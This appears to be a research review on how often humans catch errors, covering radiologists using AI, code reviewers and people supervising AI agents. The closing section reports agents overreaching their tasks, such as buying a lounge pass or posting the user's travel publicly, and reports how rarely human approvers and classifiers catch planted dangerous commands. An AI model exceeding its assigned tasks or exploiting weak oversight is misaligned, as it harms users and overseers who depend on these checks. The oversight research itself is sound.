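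An earlier Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues discuss, was less reassuring. The catch rate was 83.1% when the second reader could not see the first reader's verdict and 75.5% when they could. Recalls were also lower when the verdict was visible, as we would expect if second readers deferred to a colleague's pass. The programme had no arbitration, so a second reader who disagreed with a pass sent the woman to hospital on their own judgement. That may have made them more hesitant than English second readers, but nobody has tested this.

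Deference also seems to depend on the colleague. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 11 readers at a Scottish service where the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's verdict. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. Agreement had no measurable effect on the number of cancers found, but the study did not include interval cancers.

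### Following a machine's mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

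| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

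These figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem in hospitals. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Dutch screening, for example, recalls nobody rated 1 or 2, so confusing the two wouldn't change who is recalled. Diagnostic Imaging also reports the limitation that the radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how many they would have got right alone.

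Two smaller studies did include unaided readings. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with results the researchers had made up. Four of the X-rays showed lung cancer but were labelled normal in the made-up results. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when reading alone and between 21% and 33% after seeing the false results. Of the three readings with AI results, they did best in the one where the software drew boxes around suspicious areas on the X-rays it flagged, but that reading always came last. The percentages are very rough because there were only four cancers and five readers.

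*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI system on ten readers from the NHS screening programme. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases that it wrongly flagged. The readers' median catch rate on the cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

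This is the most direct measurement of how well radiologists catch an AI system's misses, and it suggests that the AI made them miss nearly half of the cancers they would otherwise have caught. But on the cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' false alarms also fell, from 79% to 61%, whereas simply following the AI would have raised them. Every reader did the AI round second, so both changes could have happened because readers had become less willing to recall anyone by then. The study shows that readers caught fewer cancers in the AI round, but it doesn't fully establish why.

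Eye movements provide a little more evidence. When readers examined cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). A separate study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Their overall accuracy improved, but searching this way gives them less chance of noticing a cancer in an area the AI left unmarked.

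According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the NHS researchers recommend that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false flags on their own.

### An AI system as the first reader

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found that second readers could be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for the same 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was an AI system in half of the cases and another radiologist in the rest. Either way, the second reader saw boxes around the suspicious areas and could accept, dismiss or add to them. In a random half of the cases, the researchers revealed whether the first reader was a person or a machine.

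The odds that a second reader would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what had read first and in 13.6% when they did not.

Most of the AI errors that second readers overturned were false alarms, which helps explain why this result seems to contradict the previous experiments. The second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about larger calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. They had also received a summary of the AI's common failures, whereas the radiologists in the 2023 experiment had started with ten correct suggestions. The AI raised false alarms more often than the human first readers did, so some scepticism was reasonable.

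Their scepticism led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, while they dismissed none that a human first reader had flagged. The final catch rate was 85.2% with the AI reading first and 90.7% with a radiologist reading first. A reader who discounts everything the AI flags will correct many of its false alarms without any skill at telling the right flags from the wrong ones. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* describes the same problem in a simulation of British screening, where arbitration panels removed many of the AI's false alarms but occasionally overruled it on cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected.

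Scepticism about flags also doesn't help second readers find cancers that the first reader left unmarked, because they have to search for those. Second readers caught 20 of 52 misses (38%) by AI and human first readers combined. This is close to the 33% in the Dutch programme, but the conditions were so different that the match may be a coincidence. Sossavi and colleagues do not report the AI's misses separately. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the AI system.

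### Why accurate advice may not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines how radiologists weigh a machine's opinion against their own. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without an AI system's estimates and the patient's clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by comparing the answers with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

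The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Their answers did move towards the estimates. They did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the way radiologists combine the two kinds of evidence with a formula. In simplified form, it is:

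log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its estimate should multiply the odds that the condition is present. Someone who reasons correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement (b was smaller than d). They also treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

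For example, suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of a condition at 50%. The AI's estimate, taken by itself, would triple the odds. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise the probability to 75%. But if the estimate rests on the same shadow, it adds almost nothing, and the right answer is still about 50%. A radiologist who gives the estimate half weight (b = 0.5) will answer 63%, which is still too high.

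According to the model, radiologists who only gave the AI too little weight would still benefit from it, but counting the same evidence twice can make them worse off. Someone who reads an AI agent's log and finds it plausible could make the same mistake by treating the agent's own report of success as a second confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that for most of the X-ray cases, it would be best to let either the AI or an unaided radiologist decide.

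These results are compatible with the evidence of automation bias. Anyone who gives some weight to a generally accurate adviser will do worse on the cases where the adviser is wrong, even if that weight is exactly right. A low catch rate on an AI system's misses therefore does not prove that readers trust it too much. Researchers can show that only by also looking at the cases where the AI was right.

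### Cancers in cases marked normal

The largest study of radiologists working with AI in ordinary screening, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use software with AI support. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also showed a "safety net" alert if a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious.

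The AI assessed every examination, but radiologists saw the tags only if they used the supported software. Researchers can therefore compare tagged cases that at least one reader examined with the software with tagged cases where neither reader used it.

| Cases tagged normal | At least one reader used AI support | Neither reader used AI support |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of cases** | 154,891 | 107,164 |
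| **Women recalled** | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| **Cancers found** | 20 | 25 |
| **Cancers found per 100,000 cases** | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists with AI support found a cancer in about one tagged case in 7,700. That rate was 45% lower than when neither reader could see the tag, as we would expect if the tag made people less watchful. But the numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from almost zero to about 70%. Radiologists also chose which cases to read with the software, so the two groups of tagged cases may have differed in other ways.

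Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged cases and 30 seconds on cases with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged cases were presumably easier, so the shorter time alone doesn't show complacency. Cancer was also extremely rare among them, which should raise a reader's threshold for calling a case suspicious even if they ignore the tag.

More careful reading would probably not have been worthwhile. Readers spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged case, so reading all 154,891 once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged cases, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study. Recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower.

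The safety net led to many more cancer diagnoses from far fewer cases. It showed an alert in 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had just judged normal. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these (48%), and further checks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The outcomes of the 1,156 examinations in which radiologists rejected the alert are unknown, so these may include cancers that a radiologist missed twice.

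The success may be partly due to radiologists seeing the alert only after reaching their own verdict, so it could not affect their first search. The alert also pointed to a particular place in the image, which they could check immediately. In contrast, radiologists could see the normal tag in the list of cases before opening one, and they had to search the whole image to check it.

### Better screening without better error-catching

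The best evidence that AI improves screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

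Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The catch rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the higher catch rate did not come from recalling women more readily. Sánchez adds that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

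The improvement in catch rate is hard to interpret because it was calculated from both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers that followed. Screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.0 without it. Interval cancers were only slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per thousand instead of 1.76, and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the 1.4 extra cancers per thousand would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening round. Some were presumably dangerous cancers found early, while others may never have caused harm.

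Even if we take the 80.5% at face value, it describes the AI and the radiologists together. Let A be the share of cancers that the AI flags, R the share of those flags that the radiologists accept, and H the share of the AI's misses that they catch. Then:

combined catch rate = A × R + (1 − A) × H

Very different values of H can produce the same result, as these invented examples show:

| Cancers the AI flags (A) | Correct flags accepted (R) | AI misses caught by radiologists (H) | Combined catch rate |
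|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 61% | 80.5% |
| 70% | 100% | 35% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 89% | 4% | 80.5% |

In the last example, the radiologists would lower the catch rate, since the AI would catch 90% by itself. They might still be useful for dismissing false alarms.

The combined result can also improve while people get worse at catching the machine's errors. Suppose an AI system misses 10% of cancers, and using it lowers radiologists' catch rate on those cancers from 71% to 39%, as in the NHS experiment. That lowers the overall catch rate by 3.2 percentage points. If the AI also raises their catch rate on the other 90% of cancers by more than about 3.6 points, the programme will find more cancers than before.

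To measure H in real screening, researchers need to know how many cancers the AI missed, including those the radiologists also missed. So far, PRAIM has provided only the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the cases that the AI tagged normal and they read with AI support. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years, and the interval cancers among those tagged normal should give a first estimate of how many the radiologists missed.

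## How many defects do code reviewers catch?

Most software teams keep a shared copy of their program's code. To change it, a programmer submits a pull request, which shows the proposed changes line by line. In code review, one or more colleagues read these changes and can comment, ask for revisions, and approve or reject them. Besides finding defects, reviewers aim to improve the code, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of each other's work, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026).

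Most of the problems that reviewers report would not make a program behave wrongly. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the reported problems concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change later, such as missing documentation. A long list of useful comments may therefore include few errors that affect the program's behavior.

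Code reviews used to be more formal. In 1976 Michael Fagan described code inspection, a procedure in which colleagues with assigned roles, such as moderator, met to go through the code. Today reviewers usually work alone, when they have time, and read only the changes. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) notes that this lighter process avoids some of the inefficiency of inspections but also drops the structure that kept their results reliable. Findings about formal inspections may therefore not apply to modern reviews, and the best evidence comes from recent experiments with planted defects.

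### Defects that reviewers do not think to look for

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Most were working programmers, and 105 had at least three years' professional experience. The instructions did not mention security.

Every version of the program failed to check something a user had entered. The version given to 80 reviewers allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. The version given to the other 66 accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which users could exploit. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed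 it look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in the first review** | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| **Found after the warning** | 13 of the other 28 (46%) | 7 of the other 52 (13%) |
| **Never found** | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

The two flaws have the same cause and similar remedies, but SQL injection appears in textbooks and has a recognisable pattern. Nearly half of the reviewers who missed it at first could find it once they knew there was something to find. Many said they had been focusing on other aspects of the code.

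The warning helped much less with the error involving a negative number. Reviewers knew from the warning that the code contained an error, so the rarity of errors should not have made them reluctant to report one, but two-thirds still missed this one. A reviewer who never considers what a negative number would do won't find the error, even if they are more willing to report problems.

Every reviewer who looked again had also received the warning, so the second look alone might explain part of the improvement. The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 reviewers found the first time and nobody found on the second look. This is some evidence against that explanation, but reviewers searching for a vulnerability had little reason to report an ordinary bug.

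The 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 reviewers to different instructions. The reviewers examined a 160-line change that let people register for a website and contained two security flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's password and email address to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method experts have long considered insecure.

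| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mention of security** | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| **Look for security problems** | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| **The same, with a 22-item checklist** | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| **The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change** | 41 | 46% | 68% |

When reviewers were told to focus on security, their catch rate across the two flaws rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half. The paper reports that these reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio.

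This is a large effect for a single instruction. The volunteers who searched for tools among toys and clothing were still too reluctant to report one after being told not to miss any. The code reviewers may have improved more because their instruction told them to look for a kind of problem they would otherwise have ignored, while the volunteers already knew what to look for.

The checklists made no significant difference, even though the short one included items that pointed to both flaws. But the groups were too small to rule out an effect. For MD5, the results are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall to a 28-point rise in the catch rate when reviewers also had the short checklist.

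Both experiments measured whether reviewers found the planted flaws but not how often they objected to sound code, so we cannot calculate the reviewers' sensitivity (d′). The code in the 2022 experiment also contained no ordinary bugs, which reviewers might miss more often when they are looking for security problems.

### Defects at the end of the list

Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether file order affects which defects reviewers find. They had 106 people review a change to five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. Roughly half of the reviewers saw these two files in the opposite order.

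One defect was a faulty condition that denied some customers a discount they were due. Reviewers found it 61% of the time when its file came first and 36% when it came last. The other was a missing "break" statement that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost. Reviewers found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

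Fregnan and colleagues conclude that position affected only the first defect. But the two effects do not differ significantly, so position may also have affected the second defect, either less strongly or equally, with the observed difference due to chance.

Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They seem to have searched the last file less thoroughly, as the random-search formula predicts for someone who stops sooner. Most were unaware of this, since about three-quarters thought the position of the defects had made no difference.

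Finding one defect also did not make a reviewer more likely to find the other. About half of the reviewers missed each defect, and 26 of the 106 found both, almost exactly the number expected by chance. Among the aircraft inspectors, too, doing well on one task did not predict doing well on another.

If reviewers search later files less carefully, they should miss more defects in those files. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) tested this in *Does Order Matter?* on 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed defect if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix, which they recognised from words such as "fix" or "error". The share of files counted as having a missed defect rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

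This result adds little to the evidence from the experiment. By this measure, more than half of all the files had a missed defect, which is hard to believe. Many of the later fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes the effect of a file's position with the effect of the pull request's size. Rahman and colleagues describe the association as modest.

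### Starting from an automated review

An automated review can direct a person's attention much as the order of the files does. Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems, ranging from poor documentation to wrong calculations. The developers did a third of the reviews without help and started another third from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they received a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automated.

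Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems both with and without GPT-4's review. The review itself listed 42% of the problems on average. Assuming that developers kept all of its correct comments, the formula used earlier for radiologists and AI gives a catch rate of only about 14% for the problems that GPT-4 had missed. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average, and the problems that GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too.

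The comments suggest that developers who started from GPT-4's review also searched less widely. They commented on 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for those who worked without help, and mostly stayed with the places GPT-4 had marked, like the radiologists who spent less time on unmarked parts of the breast. They reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

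Starting from an automated review saved developers no time, even when the review listed every planted problem, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. GPT-4 is now an old model. Current models would find more of the problems and so raise the combined catch rate, but that is no reason to expect people to search the unmarked code more carefully.

### When AI writes more of the code

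AI tools let programmers write more code that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

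| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A human review with a written comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Human approval without a comment** | about 50% | about 50% |
| **An automated AI review** | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed work, because the total number of pull requests was also growing. If 89% of pull requests had a human review in early 2025, the number without one had increased roughly ninefold by April 2026.

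The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers with more changes to read presumably had less time for each, though approving a change without comment does not prove that a reviewer was careless.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The rate would have fallen to 35% if reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, so they seem to have written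 about as many comments as before, or slightly more.

There is only weak evidence that people review AI-written code less carefully than code written by people. In the data from Bodkin and colleagues, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. But the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it seems to depend on who submitted the changes. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these, compared with about 50% of the same group's pull requests in early 2024.

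*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular public projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and only 16% had visible human participation. But in projects that also had pull requests written by people, human participation was almost the same for the agents' pull requests (30%) as for people's (31%). These participation rates are lower than those from the AI organisations, partly because Duma and colleagues did not count silent approvals.

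About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's work. Such a comment counts as human participation even if its writer never examined the code.

At the company with the doubling target, people were also about as likely to review an AI-written change as another change by the same author in the same month, and they wrote slightly more comments on the AI-written ones. Reviewers therefore seem to be spreading their attention over more code, whether or not AI wrote it.

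Reviewers are also changing what they look for. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked about this, 71% said that their reviews now focused more on higher-level matters, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some developers interviewed for the study trusted AI reviews to handle the smaller defects. The experiments with security flaws suggest that people will then catch few of the small defects that the AI misses, though this division of labour may still be sensible.

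### Why did the revert rate stay flat?

If human review catches many defects, reviewing fewer changes should let more defects through. Companies often undo a harmful change by submitting another change, called a revert. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as human review declined.

The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes more often. Within a week after such a change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there. Authors therefore seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

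The missing reviews may have been redundant, but losing useful reviews might also have barely changed the revert rate. Suppose that, in the changes they review, reviewers catch half of the defects that would otherwise lead to a revert. When they review 89% of changes, 55.5% of all such defects escape, and when they review 68%, 66% escape. Escaped defects therefore increase by only 19%, which would raise a revert rate of 2% to 2.4%. If reviewers catch only a fifth of the defects, the increase is 5%, which would be very hard to detect.

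Automated review could offset even the larger increase. Its coverage rose from 19% to 84% of changes, so it would need to catch only about 23% of the defects in the changes it examined, assuming that it and the human reviewers missed defects independently of each other. In that case, the human reviews would have been useful, but automated review would have replaced what they contributed.

Counting reverts also misses many kinds of defect. A change is reverted only if someone notices that the program has gone wrong, traces the fault to that change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. A program that writes passwords to a log file or accepts negative numbers can appear to work until somebody exploits the flaw. Code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble until another programmer has to change it.

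Such defects had little time to surface, because much of the growth in AI-written code came in the last few months of the study. Rapid growth can also hide an increase in reverts. If a faulty change takes two months to discover, its revert will appear in a month with many more pull requests, and will make up a smaller share of them than it would have in the month of the original change.

Earlier research does not settle whether code review keeps defects out of released software. Braz and colleagues (2021) describe a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that review reduces security bugs, but also a study of the Chromium browser project that contradicts other evidence of this benefit. Such comparisons are difficult because teams may review their riskiest changes most closely, which can make review look ineffective.

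He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that counting reverts and quick fixes misses slower kinds of damage. The experiments show that reviewers can catch a substantial share of some planted defects, so at least some of the lost reviews would probably have been useful. They may have been less useful than the average review, though, if the changes people stopped reviewing were mainly the safest ones. To find out, a company could choose at random which changes people review and follow the results for a year or more, or plant harmless defects in its own pull requests and count how many of them reviewers catch.

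## How often do people catch the mistakes of AI agents?

A code reviewer sees only the finished change. The AI agent may also have deleted data or read a file of passwords while producing it, and the code might not show either action. Catching such mistakes requires supervising the agent's actions as well as reviewing its code.

People can supervise an AI agent by approving or refusing each action before it happens. Anthropic tested this with its planted commands, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested it with people who do not work in software. Researchers have paid less attention to on-the-loop supervision, in which the agent carries on unless someone stops it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) came closest to measuring it. The experiments by Dissanayake et al. and Grunde-McLaughlin et al. mainly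 tested how well people check an agent's finished work.

| Study | What people did | How common errors were | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Approved or refused each command | One command per session | 14% |
| **Yan** | Approved or refused each action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| **Tang and colleagues** | Watched a recording of an agent and could object | One manipulative design in every task | 25–82% in the five tasks where the agent needed help |
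| **Dissanayake and colleagues** | Decided whether an agent's code was ready | Half of the solutions that passed the automatic checks | 39% |
| **Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues** | Judged an agent's answer from a record of its work | Half of the answers | 54% |

The errors differed too much to rank the studies fairly, but the catch rate was lowest in the only study where errors were rare.

### One dangerous command per session

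Most of Anthropic's testers probably did not read the dangerous command. If those who read it recognised the danger as often as the automated classifier (89%), only about 15% of the testers read it.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early on and about 5% late in long sessions. The classifier's rate did not change, so the late commands were apparently no harder to recognise. However, the testers who saw a late command may have differed from those who saw an early one. Someone who has answered 50 requests may have chosen a more complicated approach to the task, or may click faster. Anthropic does not say how many testers saw the command late, or whether it chose the position at random, so the true effect of a long session could be smaller than the fall from 17% to 5%.

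The testers and the classifier judged the same commands separately, which makes it possible to work out what each would add to the other:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, or about 5%. If either could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for the testers alone.

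If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six. In the nuclear engineers' formula, six catches correspond to a dependence weight of about 0.6, slightly above the level the engineers call high, but with so few catches the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Neither checker could see the other's verdict, so the most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both. The testers added little mainly because they caught so few commands of any kind. Even with no dependence, the combined catch rate would have been only 90.5%.

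In practice, someone who saw only the commands that a classifier had passed might catch even fewer than 5% of the dangerous ones, because dangerous commands would be rarer and the person might assume the classifier had already caught them.

Ordinary users may be more careful than the testers because their own code is at risk, although the testers knew they were being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same people would catch the next one. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every request, or all of them read about one request in seven. An employer could address the first problem by choosing supervisors carefully, but not the second.

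Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making automated approval the default. It chose the commands, and the announcement does not list them. A different set might have been harder for the classifier. The testers' low catch rate is harder to explain by the choice of commands, unless the commands were less obviously dangerous than Anthropic says.

In the flagged sessions from real use that Anthropic graded, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was also less common with automated approval (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). However, users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

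### When unwanted actions are common

People who approve actions one by one can do much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan had 34 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant asked permission for each of its 18 actions, which it described in plain language. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond the day's assigned tasks. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to post publicly that the user was travelling.

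Participants blocked 60% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the actions the tasks required. These figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7, so participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approval.

The participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers because they reviewed only 18 requests, more than a third of which were overreach, and had no other work to do at the same time. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

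The prevalence of overreach may matter less here than the other conditions. Yan had another 44 people supervise the same day with an automated reviewer, which allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten requests to the user. Seven of these ten were overreach, but participants blocked only 54% of them. If the usual prevalence effect had held, they should have blocked more of the overreach than the people who saw all 18 requests.

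Some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. Of the 34 people who saw every request, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to, but many travellers would welcome the call. If this action is excluded, the share of overreach that participants blocked rises to 68%. Participants may also have thought $12 was a reasonable price for travel insurance. A planted command that destroys data avoids this problem, because hardly anyone would want it.

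### Approval habits in everyday work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users review plans more carefully. They probably do, since plans are longer and less frequent than permission requests. But users can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

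Many users have chosen to see fewer permission requests. In June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, and users can't refuse a command that the agent doesn't show them. If dangerous commands were equally common in every session, and users caught 13.6% of them whenever requests were on, users would catch about 10% overall.

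*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share who said this about each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful in reviewing its actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who compared old and new versions of the code line by line did tend to review four kinds of action more closely, including destructive commands.

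Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Hearing about a problem probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also face more approval requests, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

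*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, which asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The share of practitioners who said they read carefully, 48%, is hard to reconcile with the paid testers' catch rate of 13.6%. Working developers may be more careful than paid testers, but people may also overestimate how closely they read. About 77% of the practitioners said they paid more attention to requests that would write or delete files or give the agent extra privileges. That policy is sensible, but they have to look at a request before they can tell whether it needs more attention.

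Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behavior. They are better evidence that many people approve actions without much scrutiny than of how many do, and neither can show how many harmful actions people approved.

### Watching an agent work

On-the-loop supervision, in which a person watches an agent's output and intervenes when necessary, is common. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they did this, and 69% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents as they worked. The most common reason for intervening in Wu's survey was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% said they had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. These answers do not show how many mistakes the developers missed.

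Tang and colleagues studied how well people supervise an agent on websites designed to manipulate their users. For example, one site had a pre-ticked box that allowed it to share the user's information. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, doing eight others. They could pause a recording at any point. Letting it run counted as approval of what the agent was doing, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

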